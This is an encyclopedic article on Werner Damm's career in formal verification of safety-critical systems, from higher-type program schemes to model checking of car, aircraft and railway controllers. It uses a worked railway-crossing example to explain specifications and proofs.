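# Werner Damm: a career in the verification of safety-critical systems

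## Werner Damm's education and university posts

Werner Damm (born 1952) is a German computer scientist who spent most of his career at the University of Oldenburg in north-west Germany. He worked on safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people, particularly the computers that steer, brake and signal in cars, trains and aircraft. There is no single accepted way to show that such a vehicle is safe. Damm published mathematical proofs, worked on checking tools that researchers and manufacturers tried on industrial designs, and chaired expert groups that advised government and industry.

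### Bonn and Aachen

Damm studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Bonn and received his Diplom, then the usual German university degree, in 1976. He completed a doctorate in computer science at RWTH Aachen in 1981 under Klaus Indermark. His dissertation was on formal semantics (the mathematical definition of what a program means) and won a prize for the best dissertation, according to *Werner Damm*, his staff biography at OFFIS, the applied computer science institute in Oldenburg where he later ran the transport division. The German title, listed in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Werner Damm*, translates as "The IO and OI hierarchies as an interpretation of schemes with recursion on higher types". The dissertation concerns programs whose procedures can take other procedures as inputs.

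He had been publishing on this for some years. The earliest papers listed for him in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, are three from 1977, one of them written with Indermark and Elfriede Fehr.

Damm also earned his habilitation, a German qualification above the doctorate, at Aachen. It normally requires a second large piece of research, and universities long expected it of anyone who wanted a full professorship. His was in computer architecture, the organisation of a processor and its memory, which was quite different from the topic of his dissertation. Judging by the titles listed in dblp, he changed subject in about 1984, when he began to write about microprograms, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor. He published a case study on verifying microprogrammed machines in 1985 and a book in German on their design and verification in 1987. As in his earlier work, he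 defined mathematically what a system does and then proved statements about it.

### The Oldenburg professorships

In 1987 Damm became professor of computer architecture at Oldenburg. His work there stayed close to hardware for some time. During the 1990s he published on VHDL, a language engineers use to describe chips, and on a processor that runs several threads of a program at once. At the end of the decade he published papers on the control units of cars and on aircraft electronics. From 2002 he headed the department for safety-critical embedded systems, and most of his work was by then in that field.

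Damm taught the introductory courses in computer engineering and two on embedded systems, served as dean of the computer science faculty, and was for a time speaker of all the university's deans. Bernhard Josko was his colleague for most of this period. Josko wrote a paper with Damm in 1983 on a logic for reasoning about programs, later became a professor in Oldenburg too, and was still a co-author in 2019.

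Besides holding his chair, Damm was the speaker of AVACS, a twelve-year research centre that Oldenburg ran with Freiburg and Saarbrücken. He was also the speaker of a research centre for what the university called socio-technical systems, in which people and machines share a task such as driving. The University of Oldenburg's *Think tank for safe mobility* put its funding at five million euros, out of 19.5 million that the state of Lower Saxony and the Volkswagen Foundation were distributing. Damm later became director of the university's research centre for human cyber-physical systems, which studies networked computers that sense and control physical processes, along with the people who use them. The University of Oldenburg's *Research Center Human-Cyber-Physical Systems* now lists Martin Fränzle, another Oldenburg computer scientist, as the centre's director.

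### The end of the chair

It is less clear when Damm gave up his chair. The University of Oldenburg's *Prof Dr Werner Damm*, a short biography on a project page that the university last changed in June 2026, still describes him as the holder. The text seems much older, because the only year it mentions is 2018 and it places him on the transport board of OFFIS, which he has left.

Damm had left his university post by September 2024. By the 10th of that month, the University of Oldenburg had put him under "Former Colleagues" in its list of computing groups, and the January 2026 version still listed him there. OFFIS, which has made him an honorary member, calls him the former head of the department. The publisher's description of *Engineering Safe and Trustworthy Cyber Physical Systems* (2025), a book of essays in his honour, on the bookseller Lehmanns' website also says that he "held" the two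 chairs. He probably left after June 2018, because the OFFIS biography mentions that month as past and describes him as leading the department, but the exact date is unclear.

Martin Fränzle is the most likely successor to Damm. According to the University of Oldenburg's page *Prof. Dr. Martin Fränzle*, he led a group called "Hybrid Systems" until March 2022 and has led a new one on the foundations and applications of cyber-physical systems since April 2022. His telephone number is the one that university articles used to print for Damm. This is weak evidence, because their groups may have merged or Fränzle may have moved into Damm's office.

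After he left, Damm co-wrote a three-part series of journal articles on human cyber-physical systems in 2024. In February 2025 he was on the programme of the University of Oldenburg's *Colloquium on Design and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* with a joint talk on the safety, acceptance and social embedding of such systems.

### A railway crossing as an example

Most of Damm's work uses a small set of ideas, which an invented railway crossing can illustrate. A road crosses two tracks, and a barrier must be down before a train passes. On each track, a sensor 1,200 metres from the road sends a pulse when a train goes by. No train travels faster than 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and the barrier takes 12 seconds to fall. A computer reads the sensors once a second and controls the barrier motor. It is a safety-critical embedded system, where "embedded" means that the computer is part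 of a larger device.

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Here the main requirement is that whenever any part of a train is on the road, the barrier is down. Logicians would write

□ (T → B)

where T means "a train is on the road", B means "the barrier is down", the arrow means "if … then" and the box means "at every moment". A barrier that never opens also meets this requirement. The specification therefore needs a second one, for instance that the barrier rises within 20 seconds once both tracks are clear.

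Engineers often draw the controller as a diagram, with boxes for its states and arrows for its reactions. Suppose one train clears the crossing in the same second that another passes its sensor. Under one arrow the controller should raise the barrier, and under another it should keep the barrier down. A formal semantics for the diagram language defines which arrow takes effect. Without one, the simulator and the controller's software could react differently, so a proof about the simulator could not be relied on for the software.

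Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification. In model checking, an algorithm does this by examining all behaviours of the model. In a crude model of the crossing, the traffic on each of the two tracks is away, approaching or on the road, the barrier is up, falling, down or rising, and the controller stores only whether a train is expected. This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 combinations. The algorithm starts with everything clear and follows every possible next step until it finds no new combinations. If it reaches one with a train on the road and the barrier not down, it prints the steps that led there.

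It would find a real mistake in this design. Train A passes its sensor at second 0 and the barrier falls. Train B, coming the other way, passes its own sensor at second 20. A clears the road at second 34, the controller registers that no train is coming, and the barrier is fully open by second 47. B arrives at second 50. Someone could test the crossing with one train at a time for years without noticing the mistake. Making the controller count trains would fix it.

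As the model becomes more realistic, the number of combinations grows very fast. Twenty more yes-or-no facts in the controller's memory would turn 72 combinations into more than 75 million. The crude model also has no clock, so a train can jump from "approaching" to "on the road" while the barrier is still falling, and the algorithm will report accidents that the distances make impossible. Adding the trains' positions and speeds fixes this and makes the model a hybrid system, which combines discrete switching with continuous change.

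The hybrid argument for a single train is short. A train covers at most 40t metres in t seconds, so it needs at least 1,200 / 40 = 30 seconds to reach the road. The computer detects the train within 1 second and the barrier is down 12 seconds later, so it is down by second 13, at least 17 seconds before the train arrives. The argument covers infinitely many cases, because it holds for every permitted speed and every way of braking and accelerating.

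Few hybrid systems are as easy to verify as the crossing. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm always answers them correctly in finite time, and for hybrid systems in general the question "can this system reach a dangerous state?" is not decidable. In the University of Oldenburg's *Intuition packaged in a formal model*, an interview he gave as AVACS was ending, Damm rather loosely described undecidable problems as ones that cannot be solved, whatever the computing power. That is true of the class as a whole, but individual problems in it can be easy, as the crossing is. He was more helpful on why the general result need not deter engineers. Theorists, he said, analyse situations that cannot occur in practice, such as an immense amount of information packed into a finite time, whereas real systems run on a clock and only so much can happen between ticks. The crossing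 computer, for example, reacts at most once a second. Excluding models that no engineer could build sometimes leaves a decidable class.

### Proofs about models and tests of devices

The 17-second margin is a fact about the model. At a real crossing, ice can hold the barrier arm, a sensor can miss a light train on rusty rails, and a driver can exceed the speed limit. The proof covers none of these, because each breaks one of its assumptions. The margin helps a little. If a worn motor needed 25 seconds instead of 12, the barrier would still be down at second 26, four seconds before the train. Researchers can also build such tolerance into the proof itself. According to the University of Oldenburg, Fränzle's interests include certificates of correctness that stay valid under disturbances such as manufacturing tolerances. Even then, somebody has to state in advance how large the disturbances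 can be.

A test of the real device, by contrast, includes the motor, the ice and the rust whether or not anyone thought of them, but it covers only the runs that took place. Suppose the barrier closes correctly 1,000 times in a row. If those closings are independent and typical of normal use, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but a rate of 3 in 1,000 would be far too high for a crossing. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million faultless closings, or 82 years at 100 trains a day. When the University of Oldenburg announced the research centre for socio-technical systems, it said that laboratory tests are not adequate for establishing the reliability of safety-critical systems and that large simulations, in close cooperation with industry, have to supplement them.

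### Proof, industrial trial and expert recommendation

Damm's work includes proofs, trials on industrial designs, and recommendations that he helped expert bodies agree on. A proof can show that a model meets its specification in every case, or that a whole class of such questions is decidable. Of the three, only a proof covers cases nobody has tried. But it cannot show that the model resembles the device, or that the specification sets the right requirements.

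In an industrial trial, researchers run a verification tool on a design that a company uses. dblp lists papers by Damm and colleagues on car control units and a radio-based signalling system, and the OFFIS publication list adds one on an avionics application. Such a trial can show that a method copes with the size and untidiness of real designs, and it may turn up errors that the company's engineers missed. But it tests only one design, quite possibly one that the partners picked because it suited the tool, so a success does not show that the tool would work on another design or that the finished product is safe.

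A committee's recommendations show what its members agree on. If carmakers, suppliers and academics sign the same list of missing test methods, that is a good reason to think the gaps are real, though members may also leave out whatever would embarrass their employers. No recommendation is evidence that a particular vehicle is safe. But committees can consider what the specification should require, which neither a proof nor a trial can determine. For instance, the requirement for the railway crossing covers only trains and a barrier, so a crossing could meet it with a car stalled on the tracks.

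## Mathematical proofs about programs and traffic systems

Damm's main results were theorems from two periods of his career. Around 1980, in Aachen, he proved what programs gain when their procedures take other procedures as inputs. From 2004 he led AVACS, whose members looked for classes of vehicle and aircraft systems that an algorithm can verify completely.

### Procedures as inputs

A procedure is a named piece of a program that other parts can call. In the simplest case, the caller passes it only data, such as a number. The language ALGOL 68 also lets the caller pass it another procedure, which may itself expect a procedure, and so on. Damm asked whether this ability makes a language more powerful.

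Allowing procedures as inputs does not let a complete programming language compute more functions, since programmers can already encode any algorithm with numbers and loops. Damm therefore studied program schemes, in which the basic operations are symbols with no fixed meaning, such as f, g and h. Two schemes are equivalent only if they compute the same function whatever the symbols mean. In *Higher type program schemes and their tree languages*, Damm (1977) proved that some schemes with procedures as inputs have no equivalent among ordinary recursive schemes.

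Damm treated each program scheme as a grammar, a set of rewriting rules that produces a "language" of strings or trees. In *Languages Defined by Higher Type Program Schemes*, an early paper, he gave a procedure that starts with g and h as its inputs and calls itself. Each call adds one f to the tree, one g to the first input and one h to the second, so the branches of the tree are fgh, ffgghh, fffggghhh and so on. The branches of an ordinary recursive scheme always form a context-free language, the type that describes balanced brackets. No context-free grammar can keep three counts equal, so no ordinary scheme is equivalent to this one. Damm credited his supervisor, Indermark, with suggesting the setting.

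### Inside-out and outside-in

His dissertation and *The IO- and OI-hierarchies* (1982), a 113-page journal article, are about two orders in which one can apply the rules of such a grammar. "IO" stands for inside-out and "OI" for outside-in. A small grammar shows the difference:

S → F(A),  F(x) → xx,  A → a or b

S becomes F(A). Working outside-in, one applies the rule for F next and gets AA. Each A then becomes a or b separately, so the results are aa, ab, ba and bb. Working inside-out, one replaces A with a or b before F copies it, so F(A) becomes F(a) or F(b), and the only results are aa and bb. The same choice arises in programming languages. A procedure can receive an expression and evaluate it at every use (call by name), or receive a value that the program has computed once (call by value). Kobele and Salvati (2015), in *The IO and OI hierarchies revisited*, point out that a grammar's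 inside-out language is always contained in its outside-in language, as it is here.

Damm arranged the languages in levels. Level 0 contains the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and level 1 contains the context-free languages. At level 2, rules can take strings as inputs, as F does. With outside-in rewriting, these rules generate the indexed languages, which the computer scientist Alfred Aho had defined in the 1960s. At level 3, a rule can take a level-2 rule as its input, and the pattern continues at higher levels.

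The extra power shows in how fast strings can grow. With S → F(a) and F(x) → F(xx) or x, each step doubles the string, so the possible lengths are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No context-free grammar produces exactly these strings. At level 3 one can pass the doubling itself as an input:

S → G(D, a),  G(f, x) → G(ff, x) or f(x),  D(x) → xx

Here ff means "apply f twice". Every step now doubles the number of doublings, and the lengths are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Damm defined such a language for every level, each with one more exponential than the last. At the time he could prove only that the first two steps up the hierarchy add new languages, and he conjectured that the later steps do too. In *The Safe Lambda Calculus*, Blum and Ong (2009) credit him and Andreas Goerdt with showing that the outside-in hierarchy is infinite, and add that little is known about the languages above level 2.

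### Matching automata and a logic for programs

Damm and Goerdt (1982), in *An automata-theoretic characterization of the OI-hierarchy*, described machines that recognise exactly these languages. A journal version, *An automata-theoretical characterization of the OI-hierarchy*, followed in 1986. An ordinary pushdown automaton, which recognises the context-free languages, reads a string and stores symbols on a stack, where it can read only the top one. A level-2 automaton has a stack of stacks and can copy the topmost stack. It can check that a string has equally many a's, b's and c's in that order by stacking one mark for each a, copying the stack, then removing one mark from the copy for each b and one from the original for each c. A level-n automaton nests its stacks n deep. Damm and Goerdt cite the Russian mathematician A. N. Maslov, who had published on multilevel stack automata in 1976.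 They connected the machines to Damm's grammars, so that a theorem about either one carries over to the other.

Damm and Bernhard Josko also worked out how to prove individual programs correct. Their 1983 paper gives a Hoare logic for a language with higher-type procedures, which can take other procedures as inputs. A Hoare logic is a set of rules for deriving statements such as "if x is 3 before this command, x is 4 after it". Procedures as inputs make this harder because the rule for a procedure must hold whatever the caller passes in. For example, if a procedure applies its input twice, the logic must be able to express that it adds 2k whenever the input adds k. Damm and Josko proved their logic sound, meaning that only true statements can be derived, and relatively complete, meaning that all true statements can be derived if every truth about the underlying data is assumed. This is a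 strong assumption because no algorithm can list all the truths of even ordinary arithmetic.

### The "safe" lambda calculus

Damm built a restriction into the type system of his grammars, and other researchers later studied it more than the grammars themselves. In 2002 Teodor Knapik, Damian Niwiński and Paweł Urzyczyn stated an essentially equivalent condition explicitly and called it safety. The term concerns a mistake that can happen in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, when one expression replaces a variable in another. It is unrelated to safety from accidents.

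Suppose a program contains the function that takes x to φ(x), and φ stands for "add x", where this other x is 5. The result should be the function that adds 5, which takes 3 to 8. But replacing φ with "add x" merges the two x's and gives the function that takes x to x + x, which takes 3 to 6. Programmers normally avoid this mistake by renaming a variable. Blum and Ong proved that it cannot occur in safe expressions, so no renaming is needed. Roughly, an expression is safe if it contains no undetermined variable of a lower order than its own. Numbers have order 0 and functions on numbers have order 1, so "add x" is unsafe because it is a function containing an undetermined number.

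Knapik and his colleagues assumed safety to prove a theorem about verification. A higher-order grammar without choices between rules generates one infinite tree, which can represent everything a program might do. They showed that for safe grammars an algorithm can decide any property of the tree expressible in monadic second-order logic, which covers most of what model checkers examine. Luke Ong then proved the same result without the safety condition. The algorithm is extremely slow in the worst case, because each level of the grammar adds another exponential to its running time.

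According to Kobele and Salvati, Paweł Parys proved that safety limits which trees the grammars can generate. The matching machines for unsafe grammars have an extra operation called collapse, which can remove many layers of the stack at once. *Higher-Order Pushdown Systems with Data* (2012) proves a related result for deterministic machines that read symbols from an infinite alphabet. With collapse, a level-2 machine can recognise a language that no machine without collapse recognises at any level. The original restriction by Knapik's group also required every function to take its inputs in descending order of complexity, but Blum's *Type homogeneity is not a restriction for safe recursion schemes* (2017) showed that dropping this requirement adds no new trees.

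In 2015 it was still not known whether safe and unsafe grammars always produce the same languages of strings, Damm's own subject. Klaus Aehlig, Jolie de Miranda and Ong had shown that they do at level 2 of the outside-in hierarchy, and *On Word and Frontier Languages of Unsafe Higher-Order Grammars* (2016) proves this by another route. Kobele and Salvati report a general conjecture that the two classes differ at higher levels. Their interest was in linguistics, where the expressions that represent the meanings of sentences are often unsafe. They dropped Damm's restriction and proved that an algorithm can still decide whether such a grammar produces anything, and whether it produces a given expression.

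### AVACS

AVACS began work in January 2004 and ran for as long as the German Research Foundation funds centres of this type. About 80 researchers took part. The University of Oldenburg's *SFB extended* put the grant for the last four years at ten million euros. The Oldenburg site, with Martin Fränzle, Ernst-Rüdiger Olderog and Oliver Theel, contributed system modelling and knowledge of the applications. Freiburg, where Bernd Becker and Andreas Podelski worked, was the centre for circuit verification. In Saarbrücken, Reinhard Wilhelm and others worked on real-time analysis, and the site was also strong in logic and probabilistic verification. The Max Planck Institute for computer science in Saarbrücken and the Czech Academy of Sciences were also partners.

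Damm said the centre's vision was to check the safety of even highly networked systems "at the touch of a button". That requires an algorithm that always finishes, and no such algorithm exists for hybrid systems in general. Two of Damm's results show how the group tried to work around this limit.

### Robust systems

Damm obtained one of these proofs with Guilherme Pinto and Stefan Ratschan, and they published it in a conference paper in 2005 and a journal version in 2007. It concerns systems that change at the ticks of a clock according to non-linear formulas. Their algorithm divides the possible states into boxes. For each box, it calculates where the next tick could lead, rounding outwards so that it may include impossible steps but never misses a possible one. This gives a finite diagram, which a model checker can search. If no path in the diagram violates the requirement, the system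 meets it. If a path does, it may exist only because of the rounding, so the algorithm makes the boxes smaller and tries again.

A simple example shows when the algorithm stops. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 that becomes x(1 − x) at the next tick, where the new value must not exceed 0.3. The true maximum is 0.25. With a single box, an algorithm that bounds x and 1 − x separately gets 1 × 1 = 1, which is too high to prove the requirement. The bound falls to 0.5 with two boxes, 0.375 with four, 0.3125 with eight and 0.28125 with sixteen, which is below 0.3 and completes the proof. If the limit is exactly 0.25, the system still meets the requirement, but the bound with n boxes is 0.25 + 1/(2n). This is always above 0.25, so the algorithm never stops.

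In the second case, even a tiny disturbance could push the system over the limit. A system is robust if a sufficiently small disturbance cannot change the answer. Damm, Pinto and Ratschan proved that for robust systems the algorithm always stops with either a proof or a real violation. They covered requirements in linear temporal logic, which can express that something must eventually happen or must never happen. They tried the method on a variant of an aircraft collision-avoidance protocol.

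They argued that safety-critical control systems are robust. This is reasonable, since nobody should approve a design that fails at the slightest disturbance, but the argument rests on good engineering practice rather than a proof. An engineer whose run has not finished also cannot tell whether the system lacks robustness or the computer needs more time. Running time is a concern because the number of boxes grows very fast with the number of variables, as the number of combinations does in the railway-crossing model.

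### Any number of cars

The other result deals with traffic with any number of cars. *Decidability of Verification of Safety Properties of Spatial Families of Linear Hybrid Automata* (Damm, Horbach and Sofronie-Stokkermans, 2016) extends a 2015 paper by the same authors. Its example is a two-lane motorway on which every car follows the same rules. Each car's sensors identify the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane. The car either approaches the car ahead or falls back, and it changes lane if the car ahead is too close and the sensors detect enough room.

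A car's journey can include endlessly many manoeuvres, so the proof first cuts it into short pieces. The authors define "entry states", for instance those in which the sensors are right and every car is far enough behind the next. They require that every change of driving mode or lane, and every sensor update, leads back to an entry state. It is then enough to check that

- all entry states are safe;
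- the cars stay safe while they drive on from an entry state without changing mode;
- they stay safe when a car then changes mode or lane;
- they stay safe when the sensors then update.

If all four hold, no sequence of these steps, however long, can lead to danger, but if any fails, some sequence leads to it.

Each check still covers infinitely many cars, but the algorithm only has to examine small groups. If a lane change causes a collision, the collision involves two cars, and the rules that allowed it refer only to those two, the cars their sensors identify, and a limited number of further neighbours. The collision would still happen if every other car were removed from the motorway. Any violation among infinitely many cars therefore also appears in a small group, so if the algorithm finds none in groups up to a certain size, there is none at all. That size depends on how many cars the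 requirement and the traffic rules refer to. In tests, the formulas contained at most 215 names for cars, and the program HAHA finished each check in under five seconds.

One of these tests failed. It required any two cars in the same lane to keep a minimum distance, and HAHA found a lane change that broke this rule. Damm and colleagues wrote that this "contradicted our intuition", because their rules allowed a lane change only if all the neighbouring cars were far enough away. The counterexample showed that a third car could have moved into the gap since the last sensor update. When they made every car update its sensors immediately before changing lane, the proof succeeded. A weaker requirement, that each car keeps its distance from the car its front sensor has identified, had passed even with outdated readings.

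The mistake would have been hard to find by testing, and finding it is probably the best evidence that the method is useful. The model of the motorway is very simple. Cars change lane instantly. A car that is falling back is never faster than the car ahead, however hard the car ahead brakes, so the model has no braking distance. The authors also say that their condition on entry states requires all cars affected by a lane change to update their sensors simultaneously, which would be difficult in real traffic.

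### Was the undecidable decided?

In his University of Oldenburg interview, Damm claimed that proving the safety of systems such as a plane's flight controls had been undecidable, "but then AVACS came along and showed that it can be done". He gave the example of a crossroads with an unlimited number of cars. If one ignores irrelevant facts such as registration numbers, he said, one can show that a proof for a specific number of cars is enough, and "a supposedly undecidable problem becomes decidable".

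Taken literally, this is wrong, because undecidability is a theorem and no later discovery can undo it. Both papers described above state that their general problem is undecidable, then prove something about a narrower class. One covers robust systems, and the other covers a family of similar cars with simple dynamics and suitable entry states. The crossroads example is a fair summary of the motorway theorem if "supposedly" means that people had confused the narrow problem with the general one.

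Damm argued, as in his remark about clocked systems, that the narrow classes are the ones engineers build. He had worked with Airbus for over 20 years, and he found it hard to reconcile aviation's falling accident rates with theorists' proofs that nobody could verify such systems. The motorway paper partly supports his argument, because its entry states follow industrial style guides, under which designers have the system enter a driving mode only when it is well inside the mode's limits, so that it does not have to leave immediately.

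But in the same interview he complained that what companies start building for practical reasons "grows into a system that is no longer analysable". If so, engineers do not always stay within the narrow classes. He said more carefully that AVACS can show how systems should be built to keep them controllable, and he reported that his colleagues in Saarbrücken had persuaded a semiconductor manufacturer to design a generation of processors that could be analysed. It therefore seems better to read the theorems as giving designers conditions that, if met, guarantee a proof.

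### Decisions based on uncertain sensing

The motorway proof holds only if sensors report correctly, though they may report late. Automated cars often use machine learning to recognise their surroundings, and it sometimes mistakes one object for another. "Safer Than Perception" (2023), which Damm wrote with Fränzle and others, sets out a method for proving that a car misjudges a safety-critical condition, such as whether the way is clear, much less often than it misclassifies individual objects.

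Any bound of this kind requires the failure rate of each classification and an assumption about how often they fail together. Suppose a car turns only if two detectors both report a clear road, and each misses one oncoming vehicle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle one time in a million. If their errors nearly always have the same cause, such as fog, both miss it almost one time in 1,000, and the second detector reduces the risk very little.

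## Verification tools tried on industrial designs

Damm began publishing theorems about cars and aircraft only in the 2000s. For most of the two decades before that, he applied proofs first to the insides of processors and then to the control units of cars, trains and aircraft.

### Microprograms and chips

A microprogram carries out each instruction of a processor as a series of smaller steps. In a "horizontal" architecture, one line of the microprogram can start several steps in the same clock tick, which saves time but makes mistakes easier. For example, if register R1 holds 3 and register R2 holds 8, a line with the steps R1 := R2 and R2 := R1 swaps their contents when both steps happen in the same tick, but leaves 8 in both registers when the second step happens a tick later. Writing different values to one register in the same tick is worse, because the result then depends on the circuit.

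Damm described such machines in AADL, an "axiomatic architecture description language" (a later language for avionics has the same initials). It can describe both the processor that programmers are meant to see and the clocked hardware underneath. For the microprogram that connects the two, he used S*, a high-level language whose details vary with the hardware. In *A microprogramming logic* (1988), Damm showed how to derive the right version of S* from any AADL description, along with a Hoare logic for it, the type of proof system he and Josko had given for procedures. The logic's rules, one of which covers steps that run in parallel, can be used to prove statements about a microprogram's timing and about conflicts between its steps.

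Gert Döhmen was Damm's main partner in this work. They wrote the 1985 case study on verifying microprogrammed machines with S*, and dblp also lists papers from 1987 and 1989 in which they extended AADL to distributed computers. Döhmen was still writing with Damm in 1999, on the aircraft and railway trials.

In the early 1990s Damm turned to the chip description language VHDL. The VHDL standard explained the language in English, so proofs first required a mathematical definition. Damm, Josko and Rainer Schlör published one in 1993, based on nets in which tokens move between places as events happen. That year Damm and Josko also wrote with Costas Courcoubetis about verifying the timing of VHDL designs. Later Damm and Amir Pnueli, who had introduced temporal logic into computer science, worked on processors that execute instructions out of order.

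### From a STATEMATE diagram to a proof

STATEMATE was a commercial design tool from the American company I-Logix. Engineers used it to draw controllers as statecharts, a type of diagram that the Israeli computer scientist David Harel invented, and to simulate them. In 1997 Damm, Josko, Hardi Hungar and Pnueli published a formal semantics for STATEMATE designs that included their timing. In *Tamagotchis Need Not Die* (1998), Brockmeyer and Wittich described a prototype that added model checking to STATEMATE. By 2000 I-Logix was selling a version of the prototype, as Bienmüller, Damm and Wittke reported in *The Statemate Verification Environment*.

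The program translates the diagrams into a simpler language and then into a state machine in which each state is a row of bits. The engineer chooses a requirement from a library of patterns, such as "never P" or "P within t time units after Q", and fills in P and Q. The program turns this requirement into a temporal logic formula, and turns any assumptions about the controller's surroundings into small extra machines that run alongside the model. A model checker then searches for a violation, and if it finds one, the engineer can replay it in the STATEMATE simulator.

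There are too many states for the search to go through them one at a time. In *Unfallpotenziale durch verbesserte Steuergeräte reduzieren* (2000), an article for his university's magazine, Damm gave the example of a car's central locking. It locks, unlocks and secures the doors, and unlocks all of them after a crash. The model needs 300 bits, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about a 1 followed by 90 zeros. A symbolic model checker avoids listing them individually by using formulas that represent whole sets of states. For example, the formula "bit 1 is on" covers half of the 2³⁰⁰ states.

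Designs much larger than this needed a further simplification, which the developers called propositional abstraction. If an engineer removes the train's speed from a model of the railway crossing, every condition that mentions the speed can be either true or false, so the simplified model can do everything the original could and more. If the controller never raises the barrier while a train is expected in the simplified model, it never does so in the original. But the requirement that the barrier is down before the train arrives will fail, because nothing now limits the train's speed. The engineer then has to work out from the reported failure which detail to put back.

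Bienmüller and colleagues gave as much attention to users as to algorithms. Most of the designers had trained in mechanical or electrical engineering, and the paper lists the "scariness of formal methods" among the industrial partners' worries. The developers therefore hid the mathematics behind buttons and diagrams. They found that test engineers liked stating a requirement and letting the model checker construct the test.

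### Trials on aircraft and cars

The same paper reports results from several trials. The airbag result is from a paper by Udo Brockmeyer, Damm, Hungar and Josko in Klein, Rumpe and Schätz's workshop proceedings, *Tagungsband Dagstuhl-Workshop MBEES* (2005).

| Design | Size of model | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW central locking, part of a British Aerospace system, and a design from another European carmaker | up to 300 state variables and 80 input bits each | conflicts of all three types in every design | 300 seconds on average |
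| British Aerospace stores management system | up to 1,200 state bits, reduced to 160 | some safety requirements verified | a couple of seconds |
| DaimlerChrysler application | four 32-bit integers and two real numbers, reduced to 80 state bits | some safety requirements verified | within 60 seconds |
| Airbag controller | not stated | 36 requirements checked | 20 minutes |

The conflicts in the first row are two arrows of a diagram that can take effect at the same time, two writes to one variable in the same step, and a read and a write of one variable in the same step. The second is an old mistake from microprogramming. STATEMATE permits all three, so they may not cause trouble until engineers generate software from the diagram. Every design contained all three types, which is good evidence that the check was worth running. It is weaker evidence of danger, because designers often considered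 two simultaneous writes harmless if the values were equal. The developers added a version of the check that ignores those writes. The paper does not report how many of the conflicts the companies' own tests had missed.

Bienmüller, Brockmeyer and colleagues had described the British Aerospace trial a year earlier, in *Formal Verification of an Avionics Application using Abstraction and Symbolic Model Checking* (1999). The design was a stores management system, which controls the weapons and fuel tanks that an aircraft carries. This trial is the most impressive of the group in scale, because 1,200 bits is four times the size that symbolic methods could otherwise handle. But the abstraction worked because each requirement depended on only a small part of the design, so it would have helped less with a requirement that depended on most of the bits.

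Damm wrote in his magazine article that the speed was possible only through close cooperation with industrial partners, especially BMW, because the developers had to know the partners' typical uses and modelling styles to optimise the tools. The published times are therefore for the type of design the developers had tuned the program for, which is another reason for caution about unfamiliar designs.

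The airbag trial shows most clearly that a proof about a diagram can miss timing faults in the real system. One example requirement in the workshop paper is that the airbag fires at most 15 milliseconds after a crash. According to the paper, the method ignores the target hardware and operating system and uses only "abstract timing". A proof of the requirement therefore cannot rule out a delay caused by a slow processor or by an operating system that runs another task first. To catch such delays, Brockmeyer and his co-authors proposed generating test cases from the verified diagram and running them on the real control unit, although they noted that no such set of tests can be complete.

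By 2003 the group had moved on to active steering, a system with more direct control over the car. It can turn the front wheels more or less than the driver's steering alone would. In *Formale Verifikation von ASCET Modellen im Rahmen der Entwicklung der Aktivlenkung*, Damm, Schulte and colleagues (2003) reported on verifying models of the system in ASCET, a design tool from a different company. The title indicates that the work was part of the steering system's development, so the engineers could still change the design if the check found a mistake.

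### Trials on a radio-controlled railway crossing

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, was preparing a system in which trains would signal level crossings by radio to close. In *Secure Decentralized Control of Railway Crossings*, Damm, Döhmen and Klose (1999) used model checking to establish safety-critical properties of a railway crossing control. Damm and Jochen Klose published a journal article on a radio-based signalling system in 2001.

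In *The Statemate Reference Model of the Reference Case Study 'Verkehrsleittechnik'*, Klose and Thums (2002) gave other research groups a common model of Deutsche Bahn's level crossing system. In this model, a train sends a closing request and the crossing acknowledges it. The train waits long enough for the lights and barrier to operate, then requests the crossing's status. The crossing replies that it is safe only if it is closed, and otherwise sends no reply. The train's computer treats every crossing as a stopping point until it receives that reply, so a lost message delays the train but does not send it over an open crossing.

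This first version of the model is deliberately simple. The radio delivers messages instantly once the connection exists. The train calculates its position by the same formula as the simulated world, so its calculated position is always exact. The line has a single track, and no second train requests the crossing until the first request has been completed. The mistake in the invented crossing, where the barrier rose in front of train B, therefore cannot occur in this model, and a model checker could search the whole model without finding it.

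### Live Sequence Charts

A statechart describes everything one device can do, but engineers often find it easier to start from a message sequence chart, which shows one episode involving several devices. Each device has a vertical line, time runs downwards, and arrows between the lines represent messages. Their weakness is that an arrow does not show whether the message always arrives or only can arrive.

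Damm and Harel separated what may happen from what must happen in an extension called Live Sequence Charts, which they published in 1999, with a journal version in 2001. Each chart is either existential or universal. An existential chart is an example, and the system satisfies it if at least one run follows it. A universal chart is a rule requiring that whenever its opening part happens, the rest follows. Each element inside a chart is also either "hot", meaning that it must happen, or "cold", meaning that it may.

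Two universal charts can describe the radio-controlled crossing:

| Opening part | What follows |
|---|---|
| The train asks the crossing for its status. | The crossing replies "safe" (cold). |
| The train reaches its braking point without a "safe" reply. | The train brakes (hot) and stops before the road (hot). |

The reply is cold because a crossing with a broken red light does not send one. If the reply were hot, every crossing would have to work perfectly, and any realistic model would violate that requirement. The braking is hot because safety depends on it. An ordinary message sequence chart would show both in the same way.

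The charts can also forbid an episode by following it with a hot condition that is never true. In Klose and Thums's model, a train may cross after a "safe" reply, or after the driver has stopped, checked the road and confirmed by hand that it is clear. The chart should therefore forbid only crossing with neither a "safe" reply nor a confirmation.

In 2001 Bienmüller, Damm, Klose and Hartmut Wittke reported in *Formale Analyse und Verifikation von Statemate-Entwürfen* that they had integrated the charts into the STATEMATE environment. An engineer could then draw how the devices should cooperate and check the devices' statecharts against the drawing.

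### Traffic Sequence Charts

Charts of messages do not describe road traffic well, because a car that cuts in front of another usually sends no message. The cars' positions and speeds are what matter. From 2017, Damm, Eike Möhlmann, Thomas Peikenkamp, Astrid Rakow and others published a series of papers on Traffic Sequence Charts, which use pictures of road scenes in place of messages. They published a formal semantics for the charts in 2018.

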